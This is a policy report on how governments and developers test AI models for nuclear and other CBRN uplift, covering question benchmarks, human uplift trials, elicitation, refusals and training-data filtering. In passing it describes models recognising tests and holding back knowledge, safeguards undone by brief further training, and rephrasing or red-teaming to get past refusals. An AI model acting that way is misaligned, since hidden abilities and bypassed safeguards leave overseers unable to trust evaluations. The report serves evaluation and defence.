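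OpenAI's larger nuclear test may have the same problem at a lower score. Every model compared except GPT-4o scored in the mid-70s. The remaining quarter of the questions could be very hard, or some of them could have wrong or disputed answers. An expert baseline would help settle this. A specialist average of 95% would show that the models had more to learn, while an average of 75% would suggest that the test had little left to measure. Scores on both nuclear tests had also passed 70%, the level above which Microsoft generally stops treating a benchmark as a useful early warning.

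Test questions can also be contaminated. If the questions and answers appear online, a model may learn them in training or look them up during the test. OpenAI regards WMDP as contaminated because it is public, although deep research scored only 3 points higher when it could browse the web. NuclearQA's questions are also public. NuclearQAv2 is based on a standard textbook that developers may well have used in training. OpenAI describes its own nuclear questions as uncontaminated because it never put them online.

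Contamination raises scores, so in a screening test it leads to unnecessary evaluations more often than to missed dangers, which is tolerable for a while. It is a more serious problem when models are compared with experts, who haven't had the chance to memorise the answers. It also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is more capable than the last one or has only seen more of the test.

### Recall without practical skill

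Another objection is that question tests mostly measure what a model can recall, which Stewart considers one of the less dangerous kinds of help. Someone building a weapon has to carry out a long series of tasks without a list of answers to choose from, and mistakes accumulate. GPT-4.5's poor results on ProtocolQA support this objection, and a workshop at Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives some evidence from the nuclear field.

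*Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025) reports on 14 teams of specialists who spent one day in May 2025 using ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on research problems. All the problems concerned civilian work, such as fusion reactors, corrosion and medical isotopes. The models did well at summarising literature, finding gaps in research and planning experiments. One team got a complete experimental programme with a budget, but the programme lacked technical detail.

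The models did much worse when the teams needed working code or input files. No team obtained production-ready code, and those using restricted simulation software could not get functioning input files. Some answers contained incorrect physical values or faulty citations. Almeldein and colleagues attribute the successes largely to specialists who knew how to phrase their requests and used the models to supplement established methods. Someone without that knowledge might not have noticed the errors.

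The workshop had no common questions, scores or control group, so it isn't a benchmark. A single day also gave the teams little time to fix problems. Some failures occurred because the models had not seen restricted software or paywalled papers. A state nuclear programme could supply its own software and data, so these failures are weaker evidence of how much a model might help such a programme. The models have also since been replaced. Still, the study shows that a model can help nuclear specialists plan but fail at carrying out the plan, which a multiple-choice score would not reveal.

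Better questions can close part of this gap. The Future of Life Institute lists a newer biology test, TroubleshootingBench, based on errors people have encountered in real laboratories. In a nuclear version, the model could read a description of a failed calculation or faulty simulation and explain the cause in writing. But only trials with human participants can directly measure whether a model that diagnoses such faults could also guide an inexperienced person.

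### The case for question tests as a screen

The best argument for question tests is that they are cheap and easy to repeat. Once evaluators have written the questions, they need no participants or laboratory, and they can test every new version of a model in the same way. OpenAI ran automated tests on o3 and o4-mini throughout their training and again on the versions it planned to release. A government could use such tests to choose which versions its few nuclear specialists should examine by hand.

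Most of the objections are also weaker when the test is used only for screening, since a high score then leads only to a closer examination. A low score can rule out the need for that examination only if the test measured the best the model could do, because refusals or a weak testing method can also lower the score.

Governments and outside researchers also need enough detail to interpret a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what developers should disclose about their benchmarks, including what a test covers, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The standard initially covers only chemical and biological tests. A nuclear version should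 at least require the number of questions, the number of answer options, who wrote and checked the questions, and how human specialists scored. OpenAI disclosed the number of questions in its nuclear tests and named their author, but gave no human scores.

No existing test is ready to serve as a nuclear screen. WMDP has no nuclear questions, NuclearQA and NuclearQAv2 concentrate on general nuclear science and engineering, and OpenAI's private sets have no expert baseline. The missing baseline is the easiest of these problems to fix. Twenty or thirty specialists, some of them with weapons experience, could answer OpenAI's 309 questions under controlled conditions, and a regulator would then know how a score of 74% compares with theirs.

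## How is a model's help to a non-expert measured?

To measure how much a model helps non-experts, evaluators have to give people a task, let some of them use the model and compare the results. Testing the model on questions leaves out the user, so it can't show whether someone with little training could turn the answers into a workable plan. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers' biological thresholds are converging on how much a model helps non-experts, so developers increasingly need evidence from such comparisons to apply their own policies.

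### The controlled uplift study

In a controlled uplift study, researchers recruit people who resemble the assumed user and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups do the same task under the same time limit. The control group has public tools such as a search engine, while the treatment group also has the model. Specialists grade the work without knowing which group it came from, and the difference between the groups' average grades is the estimated uplift.

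The control group matters most, because it shows how well people do without the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that graders give plans written with a model an average of 6 out of 10, and plans written with only a search engine an average of 5.8. In that case, the model has added almost nothing. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contains more capable people. Blind grading stops specialists from marking a plan up or down because they know a model helped to write it.

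Two uplift studies can still measure very different things. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids that informal label because it doesn't specify the design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. The studies also differ in their participants. McCaslin and colleagues point out that researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which of a terrorist's traits matter and find volunteers who share them. A developer's employees are easy to recruit but may have more technical skill than many attackers.

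The choice of comparison can also change what a study measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether a new model, Beam, helped novices plan biological work more than Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. The result was not statistically significant. This design measures what Beam's release would add to the models already available, and Raman and colleagues warn against that kind of comparison.

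### RAND's 2024 study

An early controlled study shows why the number of participants matters. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise at RAND, a US research organisation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks on paper. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The main comparison used twelve teams of three people. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

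Specialists in biology and security scored each plan's feasibility in their own field from 1 to 9. The researchers combined the two scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack fails if it is infeasible in either field. A plan that scored 9 for security and 1 for biology would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The graders did not rate any plan satisfactory.

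The teams' own skills seemed to matter more than the models. Three extra teams, all with a model, had different backgrounds from the other twelve. Two lacked experience in both biology and chatbots, and their plans ranked last and third from last. The third team, experienced chatbot users, had the highest score of all, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to its careful reading of academic papers. With only four control teams, one unusually good or bad team could hide a real effect. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should not treat the findings as conclusive. Since the models are also long out of date, the study now matters mainly as an example of method.

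### How the Threshold Exceedance study worked

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published the largest study so far to cover nuclear and radiological threats. They call it a test of "threshold exceedance criteria", conditions they fixed before collecting data. The conditions cover who may take part, which stages of an attack a plan must address, and how large a gain counts.

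The researchers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. The researchers checked each person's courses and experience against the study's minimum and maximum levels of training, which left 527 usable participants. Each participant planned alone, in one of three groups that the researchers tried to balance for previous experience with chatbots.

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
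|---|---|---|
| A | Write a plan with a search engine | Revise the same plan with the model |
| B | Write a plan with a search engine | Take no part |
| C | Write a plan with the model | Take no part |

These groups allow two comparisons. The researchers measured help with writing a plan from scratch, which the paper calls "generative" uplift, by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of Groups A and B. They measured help with improving an existing plan, or "revisionist" uplift, by comparing Group A's plans before and after revision. A model might be good at one kind of help and bad at the other. In at least one domain, the two comparisons showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions.

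In the revision comparison, no group revised its plans without the model. People given another four hours and a fresh look at their plans would probably improve them anyway, so some of any gain on the second day could come from the extra time rather than from the model. A group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects. The comparison for writing from scratch doesn't have this problem.

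Another bias may have led the study to understate the uplift. The paper says that participants without the model had a search engine "instead", which may mean that those with the model could not search the web. If so, the study compared two tools that a real attacker would use together.

### Grading the plans

At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan, and both kinds of expert estimated its overall chance of success. If two graders differed by three points or more on an eleven-point scale, or by 30 percentage points or more on a probability, the researchers brought in another expert.

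Staff checked the plans before grading and removed remarks such as "the LLM told me", which would have revealed who had used the model. Graders had to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. Otherwise, one early mistake would have lowered the scores for the rest of the plan and made it impossible to tell where the model helped. Graders were also told not to penalise short notes if the author could clearly have supplied more detail with more time, since a real attacker might have months to plan.

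### The rule for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues count uplift as "material" only if the gain is at least 10% of the measure's range and is statistically significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of comparisons. Ten percent of the range is one point on an eleven-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability. Both conditions must hold for writing from scratch and for revising.

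The study uses a Bonferroni correction because it compares many measures across several stages of each plan. If researchers made 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the model had no effect, they would still have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to meet a 0.25% level. This makes false alarms rare but real effects easier to miss.

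A minimum gain is also required because even a trivial improvement becomes statistically significant in a large enough study, and a regulator has no reason to act on one.

Under this rule, a gain on a single measure at a single stage is enough, so a model doesn't have to improve the whole plan. But a model that helped people write much better plans would not count if it couldn't also improve plans that people had already written. That requirement seems hard to justify for a regulator worried about beginners, who start with nothing.

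### Results by domain

The researchers also asked whether the model's instruction was as good as an expert's. Specialists rated it on a four-level scale, and the model passed in a domain if at least 10% of the ratings were "expert-level equivalent" or higher. It passed in all four domains but met the rule for material uplift only in the radiological one.

| Domain | Plans written or revised with the model | Rated expert-level or higher | Average estimated chance of delivery | Historical rate used as the cut-off | Material uplift |
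|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

"Delivery" means releasing the harmful agent as planned or, in the nuclear scenario, obtaining the material and moving it to its destination. Each estimate is the lower of two averages, one from the technical experts and one from the operational experts. Gupta and colleagues compared these estimates with the record of real plots to judge whether the model's help was reliable. For example, three of 42 known radiological plots led to a release, so the radiological cut-off is 7%.

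This reliability test doesn't show whether the model made success more likely, because it uses only plans made with the model. It also sets the lowest cut-off where real attackers have failed most often. The chemical plans' 11% would have passed the radiological cut-off, and the radiological plans' 23% would have failed the chemical one. The nuclear cut-off is based on 23 known thefts or illicit transfers, and the authorities recovered the material in 19 of them. Undetected thefts are missing from that record, so the true success rate could be higher.

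Another test checked whether the model gave any practical scientific instructions. Software searched each conversation for at least one word typical of instructions and one typical of science. In every domain, between 96% and 98% of the plans passed, against a cut-off of 70%. Because the pass rates were so high and so similar, the test gives a regulator little help in distinguishing one domain from another.

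### Expertise and uplift give different verdicts

With this study's cut-offs, an expertise trigger would flag the model in all four domains and an uplift trigger only in the radiological one.

Changing the expertise cut-off would not make the two agree. If it were raised from 10% to 30%, the model would no longer be flagged in biology or the nuclear domain, but it would still be flagged in chemistry, where the study found no material uplift. Any cut-off low enough to flag the radiological result would also flag the chemistry result, because the model scored 68% in the radiological domain and 69% in chemistry.

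The two measures differ partly because uplift subtracts what people can do without the model. If good chemical guidance is already easy to find online, a model can explain it as well as a professor and still add little. Participants may also have received expert instruction and failed to use it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. In chemistry, revising with the model improved the operational side of plans by nearly enough to count, but it didn't improve the technical side.

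Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction has become a basic ability of such models and no longer separates dangerous domains from harmless ones. This ability is therefore a poor reason to restrict a model. If a government had restricted this one because of its 69% score in chemistry, students would have lost a good tutor, and the study gives no evidence that the restriction would have hindered attackers much.

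Expertise may still be worth a closer look. Gupta and colleagues give medium priority to finding out why the model helped users reach expert-level nuclear plans in a preliminary test. They measured uplift only for people with little training. An engineer who could follow all of the same instruction might benefit more from it, so the absence of uplift for novices doesn't settle whether an expertise trigger was right.

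### Amazon's verdict on its own model

Amazon's reporting of the results shows how much a verdict depends on whether it covers each domain separately or all four together. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study. It reports that the model stayed below Amazon's overall CBRN threshold, despite a "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain.

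Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", so read literally, one kind of weapon is enough to meet it. By the July paper's rules, the radiological results met every criterion, including material uplift and reliability, yet the paper's summary describes the model as below the threshold overall. Neither paper explains how a model can exceed the criteria in one domain and still be below the threshold overall. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring a separate verdict for each domain.

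After the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model further against the kinds of help that had caused the uplift and updated its content filters, according to Gupta and colleagues. They report that the model then fell below the cut-offs in a new round of tests. This is how an intervention trigger should work, but the second result applies to the model with its new safeguards and doesn't show that it had lost the underlying knowledge.

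Amazon also had a lot of control over the process. It tested its own model, chose the remedy and reported that the remedy worked. Krishna and colleagues describe Nemesys as an independent auditor, but its staff helped design the criteria and co-wrote the July paper. Fixing the criteria in advance limits how far anyone can adjust them to suit the results. Even so, Gupta and colleagues set the cut-offs for expert-level and practical instruction after consulting their experts, and other experts might have chosen different ones. A government would need to repeat the study, or at least see the grades, before relying on it.

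### Do the numbers add up?

The July paper gives the number of participants as 527, but the groups it lists for the four domains add up to 531, and it doesn't explain the difference. Four people are too few to change the conclusions, unless they all belonged to one small group.

There were 67 expert graders, although the paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78. The difference is probably due to some experts being counted twice. The paper lists eleven technical experts for the radiological domain and eleven for the nuclear domain, and describes the two panels as largely overlapping. If the same eleven people served on both, the total is 67. The results in these two domains would then depend heavily on those eleven people's judgement.

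The January report's figure of "nearly 800 participants" is harder to match to the July paper. It might include graders and people whose plans the researchers could not use, but neither paper confirms this, or even that both describe the same study. Only the January report names the model.

More importantly, it is unclear whether the radiological result met the rule for material uplift, which requires a sufficient gain both in writing plans from scratch and in revising them. The results table lists it as material uplift, but the text reports significant technical gains only for plans written from scratch, and the recommendations mention only that kind of help. Technical experts gave radiological plans written with the model an average 28% chance of delivery, but only 17% for those revised with it. On that measure, revision could have met the rule only if the same plans had averaged 7% or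 less beforehand.

The table may be right, because the revision comparison may have passed on some other measure. If it didn't, the radiological result doesn't meet the paper's definition of material uplift, although the help with writing plans would still be a good reason for concern. A regulator should require developers to publish the size of the gain in each comparison, which would resolve the question.

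The paper is also unclear about what the experts rated as expert-level. One sentence describes ratings of each attack plan, and another describes ratings of sampled conversations. A plan reflects the participant's work as well as the model's, so if the experts rated plans, the 69% in chemistry partly measures how well the students wrote.

### What the nuclear result covers

The study's finding of no material nuclear uplift applies only to smuggling by people with little nuclear training. The smuggling scenario's budget was ten times larger than those of the other scenarios. The scenario had no casualty estimate because the plan ended before any attack.

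The rule itself also made nuclear uplift difficult to detect. Technical experts estimated the chance of delivering the material at 8% for plans written with the model and 9% for plans revised with it. Even if the unaided plans had no chance, the gain would have been smaller than the ten percentage points required to count as material uplift on this measure. A model that doubled the overall chance from 4% to 8% would not have counted either. Material uplift could still have appeared on other measures, such as the accuracy of a single stage.

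A rule based on a ten-point gain suits measures that start near the middle of the scale. For rare events with terrible consequences, the ratio of the chance with the model to the chance without it may matter more, since doubling a small chance of a nuclear attack doubles the expected harm. But graders have trouble estimating small probabilities, and the ratio of two estimates is even less certain than the estimates themselves. A nuclear study could report both the point gain and the ratio and let the regulator decide which to use.

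No one carried out the plans in any domain. Gupta and colleagues accept that the experts' estimates are projections and that carrying out the attacks would be unethical. A convincing plan might fail at the first practical step, and someone with a clumsy plan might still succeed by learning along the way.

### From plans to laboratory work

Researchers can test a model's help more realistically by replacing the dangerous task with a safer one that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that did this with 153 novices. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and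 OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The null result doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A regulator who took this result as proof of safety would be relying on a trial that would probably have missed an effect of that size.

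Other results suggest some help. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models may have slightly reduced success or substantially increased it. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

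The participants' experience helps explain why models that scored high on biology questions gave only modest help in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading instructions. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong supplies, and novices would have had trouble noticing these errors. People who used the models more did no better in the cell-growing task.

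Novices seem to gain more when the whole task takes place on a computer. In a 2026 study by Arora and others, listed by Gupta and colleagues, 57 novices answered biology questions about four times as accurately with models as without them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, calls the laboratory evidence mixed and suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers.

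### Lessons for a nuclear study

A nuclear version of the laboratory trial would also need safer substitute tasks. Participants could diagnose faults in civilian simulations or plan the handling of harmless materials, with and without a model. Researchers should recruit both graduate engineers and beginners and report their results separately. They should also run a pilot to find tasks that some people, but not nearly all, can complete unaided, because the biology trial lost most of its statistical power by using tasks that were too hard.

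Researchers disagree about whether such a study should aim for a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, argues for describing in detail how a model changes what people do instead of running formal significance tests. A detailed description would help a developer decide which answers to block. But the paper's argument assumes that nobody needs a yes-or-no answer, and a regulator with an intervention trigger does need one. The same study could provide both if the researchers fixed the decision rule in advance and recorded how participants used the model.

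The time a trial takes is a harder problem. During the eight weeks of the biology trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants got access to both partway through. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the trial ended. A government can't run a study like this before every release, so it would have to choose a few models for full trials and use quicker tests for the rest.

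## Does a low score show that a model is safe?

A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge is reassuring only if evaluators know why the model scored low. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it and refuse to share it. The evaluators may have asked in a way that didn't bring out what the model can do, or tested it without the search engine and software that its users will have. Only a lack of knowledge suggests that the model can't help an attacker, and further training or better tools can change that.

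### Telling the explanations apart

Evaluators can tell these explanations apart by repeating the same questions and changing one condition each time. The table shows one model's scores on a written test on which nuclear specialists have a median score of 65%. All the scores are invented.

| Version tested | Score | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The released product, asked plainly | 15% | |
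| The same model without its safeguards | 48% | It had been refusing questions it could answer |
| With better prompts and more time to reason as well | 59% | The earlier prompts had not brought out its full ability |
| With a search engine and calculation software as well | 70% | It had lacked tools |

A regulator who saw only the released product's score would think the model was far below the specialists, but it beats them when it has tools and no safeguards. If evaluators had removed the safeguards and added the tools at the same time, they would not know which change mattered more. If the score had stayed near 15% throughout, evaluators could conclude that the model probably lacks the knowledge.

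Further training is a stronger check on whether knowledge is missing or only hidden. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo earlier safeguards built into downloadable models. A model whose score jumps after so little training probably had the knowledge all along, while one whose score stays low after much more training on relevant text probably never had it.

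### Refusals

A refusal usually counts as a wrong answer. If a model refuses 40% of the questions and gets 75% of the others right, it scores 45%. Leaving out the refused questions would raise the score to 75%, but that could be misleading too. The model probably refused the most dangerous questions, which may also be the hardest.

Evaluators therefore need to read the answers as well as score them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives advice from government evaluators representing nine countries and the EU. It recommends checking transcripts, especially those of failed runs, for subtle refusals, misread instructions and formatting errors. In large tests, software can search for typical refusal phrases, or another model can scan the answers if people check a sample of its judgements.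 According to the guidance, however, there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. A deliberately vague answer may also look the same as one from a model that lacks the knowledge.

Testing a version without refusal training or filters avoids most of this problem. OpenAI gave its nuclear specialists a version of o3-mini without refusal training, and developers give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A version with reduced safeguards may still refuse some questions, so evaluators should also read the transcripts.

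### Bringing out a model's full ability

Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's ability "elicitation". They can reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer, give it more attempts or train it further on similar tasks. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends using such methods to maximise performance. It also advises evaluators to allow for any extra effort attackers could put in when they interpret the result.

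Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators adjust their prompts using the same questions that produce the final score. The International Network suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for refining the method and 20–30% for the final result. With OpenAI's 222-question nuclear test, that would leave about 44 to 67 questions for the final result, and the margin of error for a score of 70% would grow from 6 points to between 11 and 14. These proportions are only a rule of thumb, but anyone writing a nuclear test should write many more questions than the final score requires.

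The number of attempts matters as well. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of being right at least once in ten. Ten attempts make the model more dangerous only if the user can recognise the correct answer. A novice probably can't, but a state's engineers might be able to check each answer with a simulation. Evaluators should therefore decide how many attempts to count, and how to score them, based on the user the threshold assumes.

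Tools can also make a large difference to a model's score. NIST cites pilot studies by the US and UK AI safety institutes in which models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and specialist biology software. A test of a model's nuclear knowledge should provide the calculation and simulation tools that the assumed user could obtain, including restricted software if that user is a state.

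If evaluators have tried all this and the score is still low, it is much stronger evidence that the model is safe. NIST considers failure on one step of a harmful task a strong sign that a model can't complete the whole task. That is reasonable for a model working alone, but a state's engineers could do the step the model fails and use the model for the others. A low score on one step is therefore weaker evidence that the model gives no uplift than that it can't complete the task alone.

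Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would with ordinary users. The International Network says this makes it less certain that test results will hold in real use. Evaluators can't rule out test recognition just because a model never mentions being tested, and the Network wants them to report any signs of it with the score. The possibility weakens confidence in low scores more than in high ones, because a model can hold back knowledge more easily than it can fake it.

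### Why regulators need two measurements

A regulator needs to know what the model could do without safeguards and what the released product lets people do. Tests without safeguards show what someone could do with the model if they stole it or found a way around its safeguards, while tests of the product show how much of that the public can do now. NIST suggests testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of the finished product.

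A regulator that measured only a model's ability would treat a well-protected product and an unprotected one alike. Testing only the product could miss a dangerous ability until the safeguards failed. They could fail quickly. NIST describes safeguards as often brittle and notes that models will often comply with a harmful request once someone rephrases it.

Anthropic tested its nuclear filter on hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and NNSA confirmed that the filter's scores matched the intended labels. This is evidence that the filter can recognise dangerous conversations, but it doesn't show how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons or how well the filter withstands someone determined to get past it.

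Testing the product properly requires a red team, a group of people who try to defeat its safeguards. NIST recommends giving the team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have, and comparing its expertise, time and resources with the attacker's. If the team has less, evaluators can compensate by giving it extra access or breaking the task into smaller parts. NIST also recommends recording the lowest level of access the team needs to succeed. If the ordinary chat window is enough, the released product is already unsafe, but if the team needs the model's weights, the priority should be protecting them from theft.

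### Open-weight models

A low score on the product test is very weak evidence that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is safe. Users can remove the model's refusals, ignore any filters that came with it and train it on new material. The developer can't monitor what they do or withdraw their copies.

Removing safeguards also takes little computing power. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models further on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text related to biological threats, far more than most earlier safeguards could withstand. Each training run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the safeguards they tested, so a company adapting a model with that safeguard for harmless work could weaken its protections by accident.

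Evaluators should test an open-weight model with its refusals removed, then test it again after further training on relevant public text. They need to set the amount of training in advance, because a model can learn almost any subject with enough data and computing power. That amount should depend on the assumed user, with a few days on rented chips for a small group and much more for a state. A state could also train the model on its own unpublished documents, so a low score after training on public text is less reassuring when the assumed user is a state.

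### Filtering the training data

If hazardous knowledge is hard to hide once a model has learned it, developers could try to stop the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, which excluded 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage.

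Multiple-choice questions were a poor test of what the models had learned. Always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original biology questions, so a model with no relevant knowledge could appear to have some. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

The filtered models scored about as well as chance on that version and showed no loss of unrelated ability. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on hazardous text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use the answer when the researchers supplied a passage containing it, so a filtered model that scores badly on its own may do well with a search engine. No defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied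 passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search could read the same material without the model, which limits the uplift. That argument is weaker for a novice who needs the model to explain the material.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that filtered content from all four CBRN domains, including nuclear. A small model scored each training document for harmfulness, and the researchers trained a new model without the documents that scored too high. The new model answered 30.8% of hazardous questions correctly, compared with 33.7% for a model trained without filtering. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance. It caused no significant loss on tests of harmless abilities.

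However, this result is not evidence about nuclear knowledge, because the hazardous questions came from WMDP, which has no nuclear questions. Chen and colleagues also used WMDP questions to create the harmful documents they used to compare possible filters, so the filter's measured accuracy may not apply to nuclear text either. They did not determine how much knowledge further training could restore, leaving that for later work. The unfiltered model was also barely better than guessing, so it is hard to predict how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

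*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It reduces unwanted ability as much as document filtering does and preserves more of the ability developers want to keep. The study used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. None of these three studies measured how filtering affects a model's nuclear knowledge.

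Companies reveal little about how they filter training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it reused its CBRN filters to screen the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models for harmful content, especially on biosecurity. One of these models answered 79% of NuclearQAv2's textbook questions correctly, so the filters evidently left in plenty of ordinary nuclear engineering. How much weapons-related material they removed is unknown.

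Filtering may also do less against nuclear risks than biological ones. If OpenAI is right that the crucial information about nuclear weapons is classified, most of it should already be missing from public training data. A model could still work out the missing parts from ordinary physics, which a developer can't filter out without making the model useless to engineers. NIST warns that filtering has a similar limit in biology, because a model may apply what it learned about one subject to another that the developer left out.

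### When to test again

Even a well-run test's results can go out of date. NIST's guidance recommends measuring hazardous abilities during training, after training and when a developer builds the model into a product. It warns that after release, users may find tools or methods that evaluators never considered. It suggests forecasting how much these could improve the model's abilities and leaving a margin of safety that is larger for more severe or less certain risks. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying advanced models require recurring evaluations and reassessment after any material change in performance.

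NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) are voluntary and set no fixed interval for retesting. They have appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse, but none on nuclear or radiological misuse. They are still a draft, according to a March 2026 copy. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports on very large developers would come closer to a fixed schedule, but they would not necessarily involve new tests of every model.

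A regulator could require new tests both on fixed dates and after certain events. When a developer adds a tool, evaluators can repeat the earlier questions with that tool and run a full evaluation only if the score rises towards the cut-off. After further training, they would need to repeat both measurements, because training can add knowledge and weaken refusals at the same time. Scheduled tests would detect the effects of changes outside the developer's control, such as a new way around the safeguards. These tests matter most for open-weight models, since people who modify their own copies have no reason to tell a regulator. Evaluators could test the most widely downloaded modified versions along with the original.

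The closer a model is to the cut-off, the sooner it needs another test. Suppose that better tools and prompts added eight points to an earlier model's score in the year after its release. If the cut-off is 65% and a new model scores 60%, the same rate of improvement would bring it to the cut-off in about seven and a half months. A regulator could schedule the next test for six months after release, or treat the model as if it had already reached the cut-off. The regulator could wait much longer to retest a model that scored 30%, unless its developer gave it new tools or trained it further.

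## What can governments test in secret, and should the threshold be secret too?

The tests described so far use public information, so they can't show whether a model has worked out the parts of nuclear weapons design that governments keep secret. Only a government can check that, and it has to do so in secret. For cyber abilities, the US government has also made the threshold secret.

### Restricted Data

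The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a legal category for nuclear secrets called Restricted Data. It covers information about the design, manufacture, and use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to generate energy. It excludes information the government has declassified.

Government information usually becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produced it or how, which lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine. A student who deduced a weapons secret from library books would have created Restricted Data without seeing a classified document.

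The best-known court case on the doctrine began in 1979, when *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had interviewed scientists and government employees and used only public information. The government argued that the danger lay in explaining "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the doctrine.

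The case matters here because a language model also combines scattered public facts. Zhang and Henderson also cite John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 from public sources. The government classified his work. Neither man built anything or had access to secrets, but both produced material that the government considered secret.

### Why a company can't mark the answers

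Grading a model on weapons design requires the correct answers, some of which are Restricted Data. A company can't keep them without cleared staff and secure premises. It also can't get around this by hiring a former weapons scientist to grade the model, because telling the company which answers were correct would disclose the secret.

The test questions are sensitive too, because a list of the problems that weapons designers find hardest would help a foreign programme decide what to work on, even without the answers.

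Thorough testing could also create a legal problem for a company, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. If its staff got a model to produce a real secret, the transcript might be Restricted Data as soon as it was generated, stored on the company's ordinary servers.

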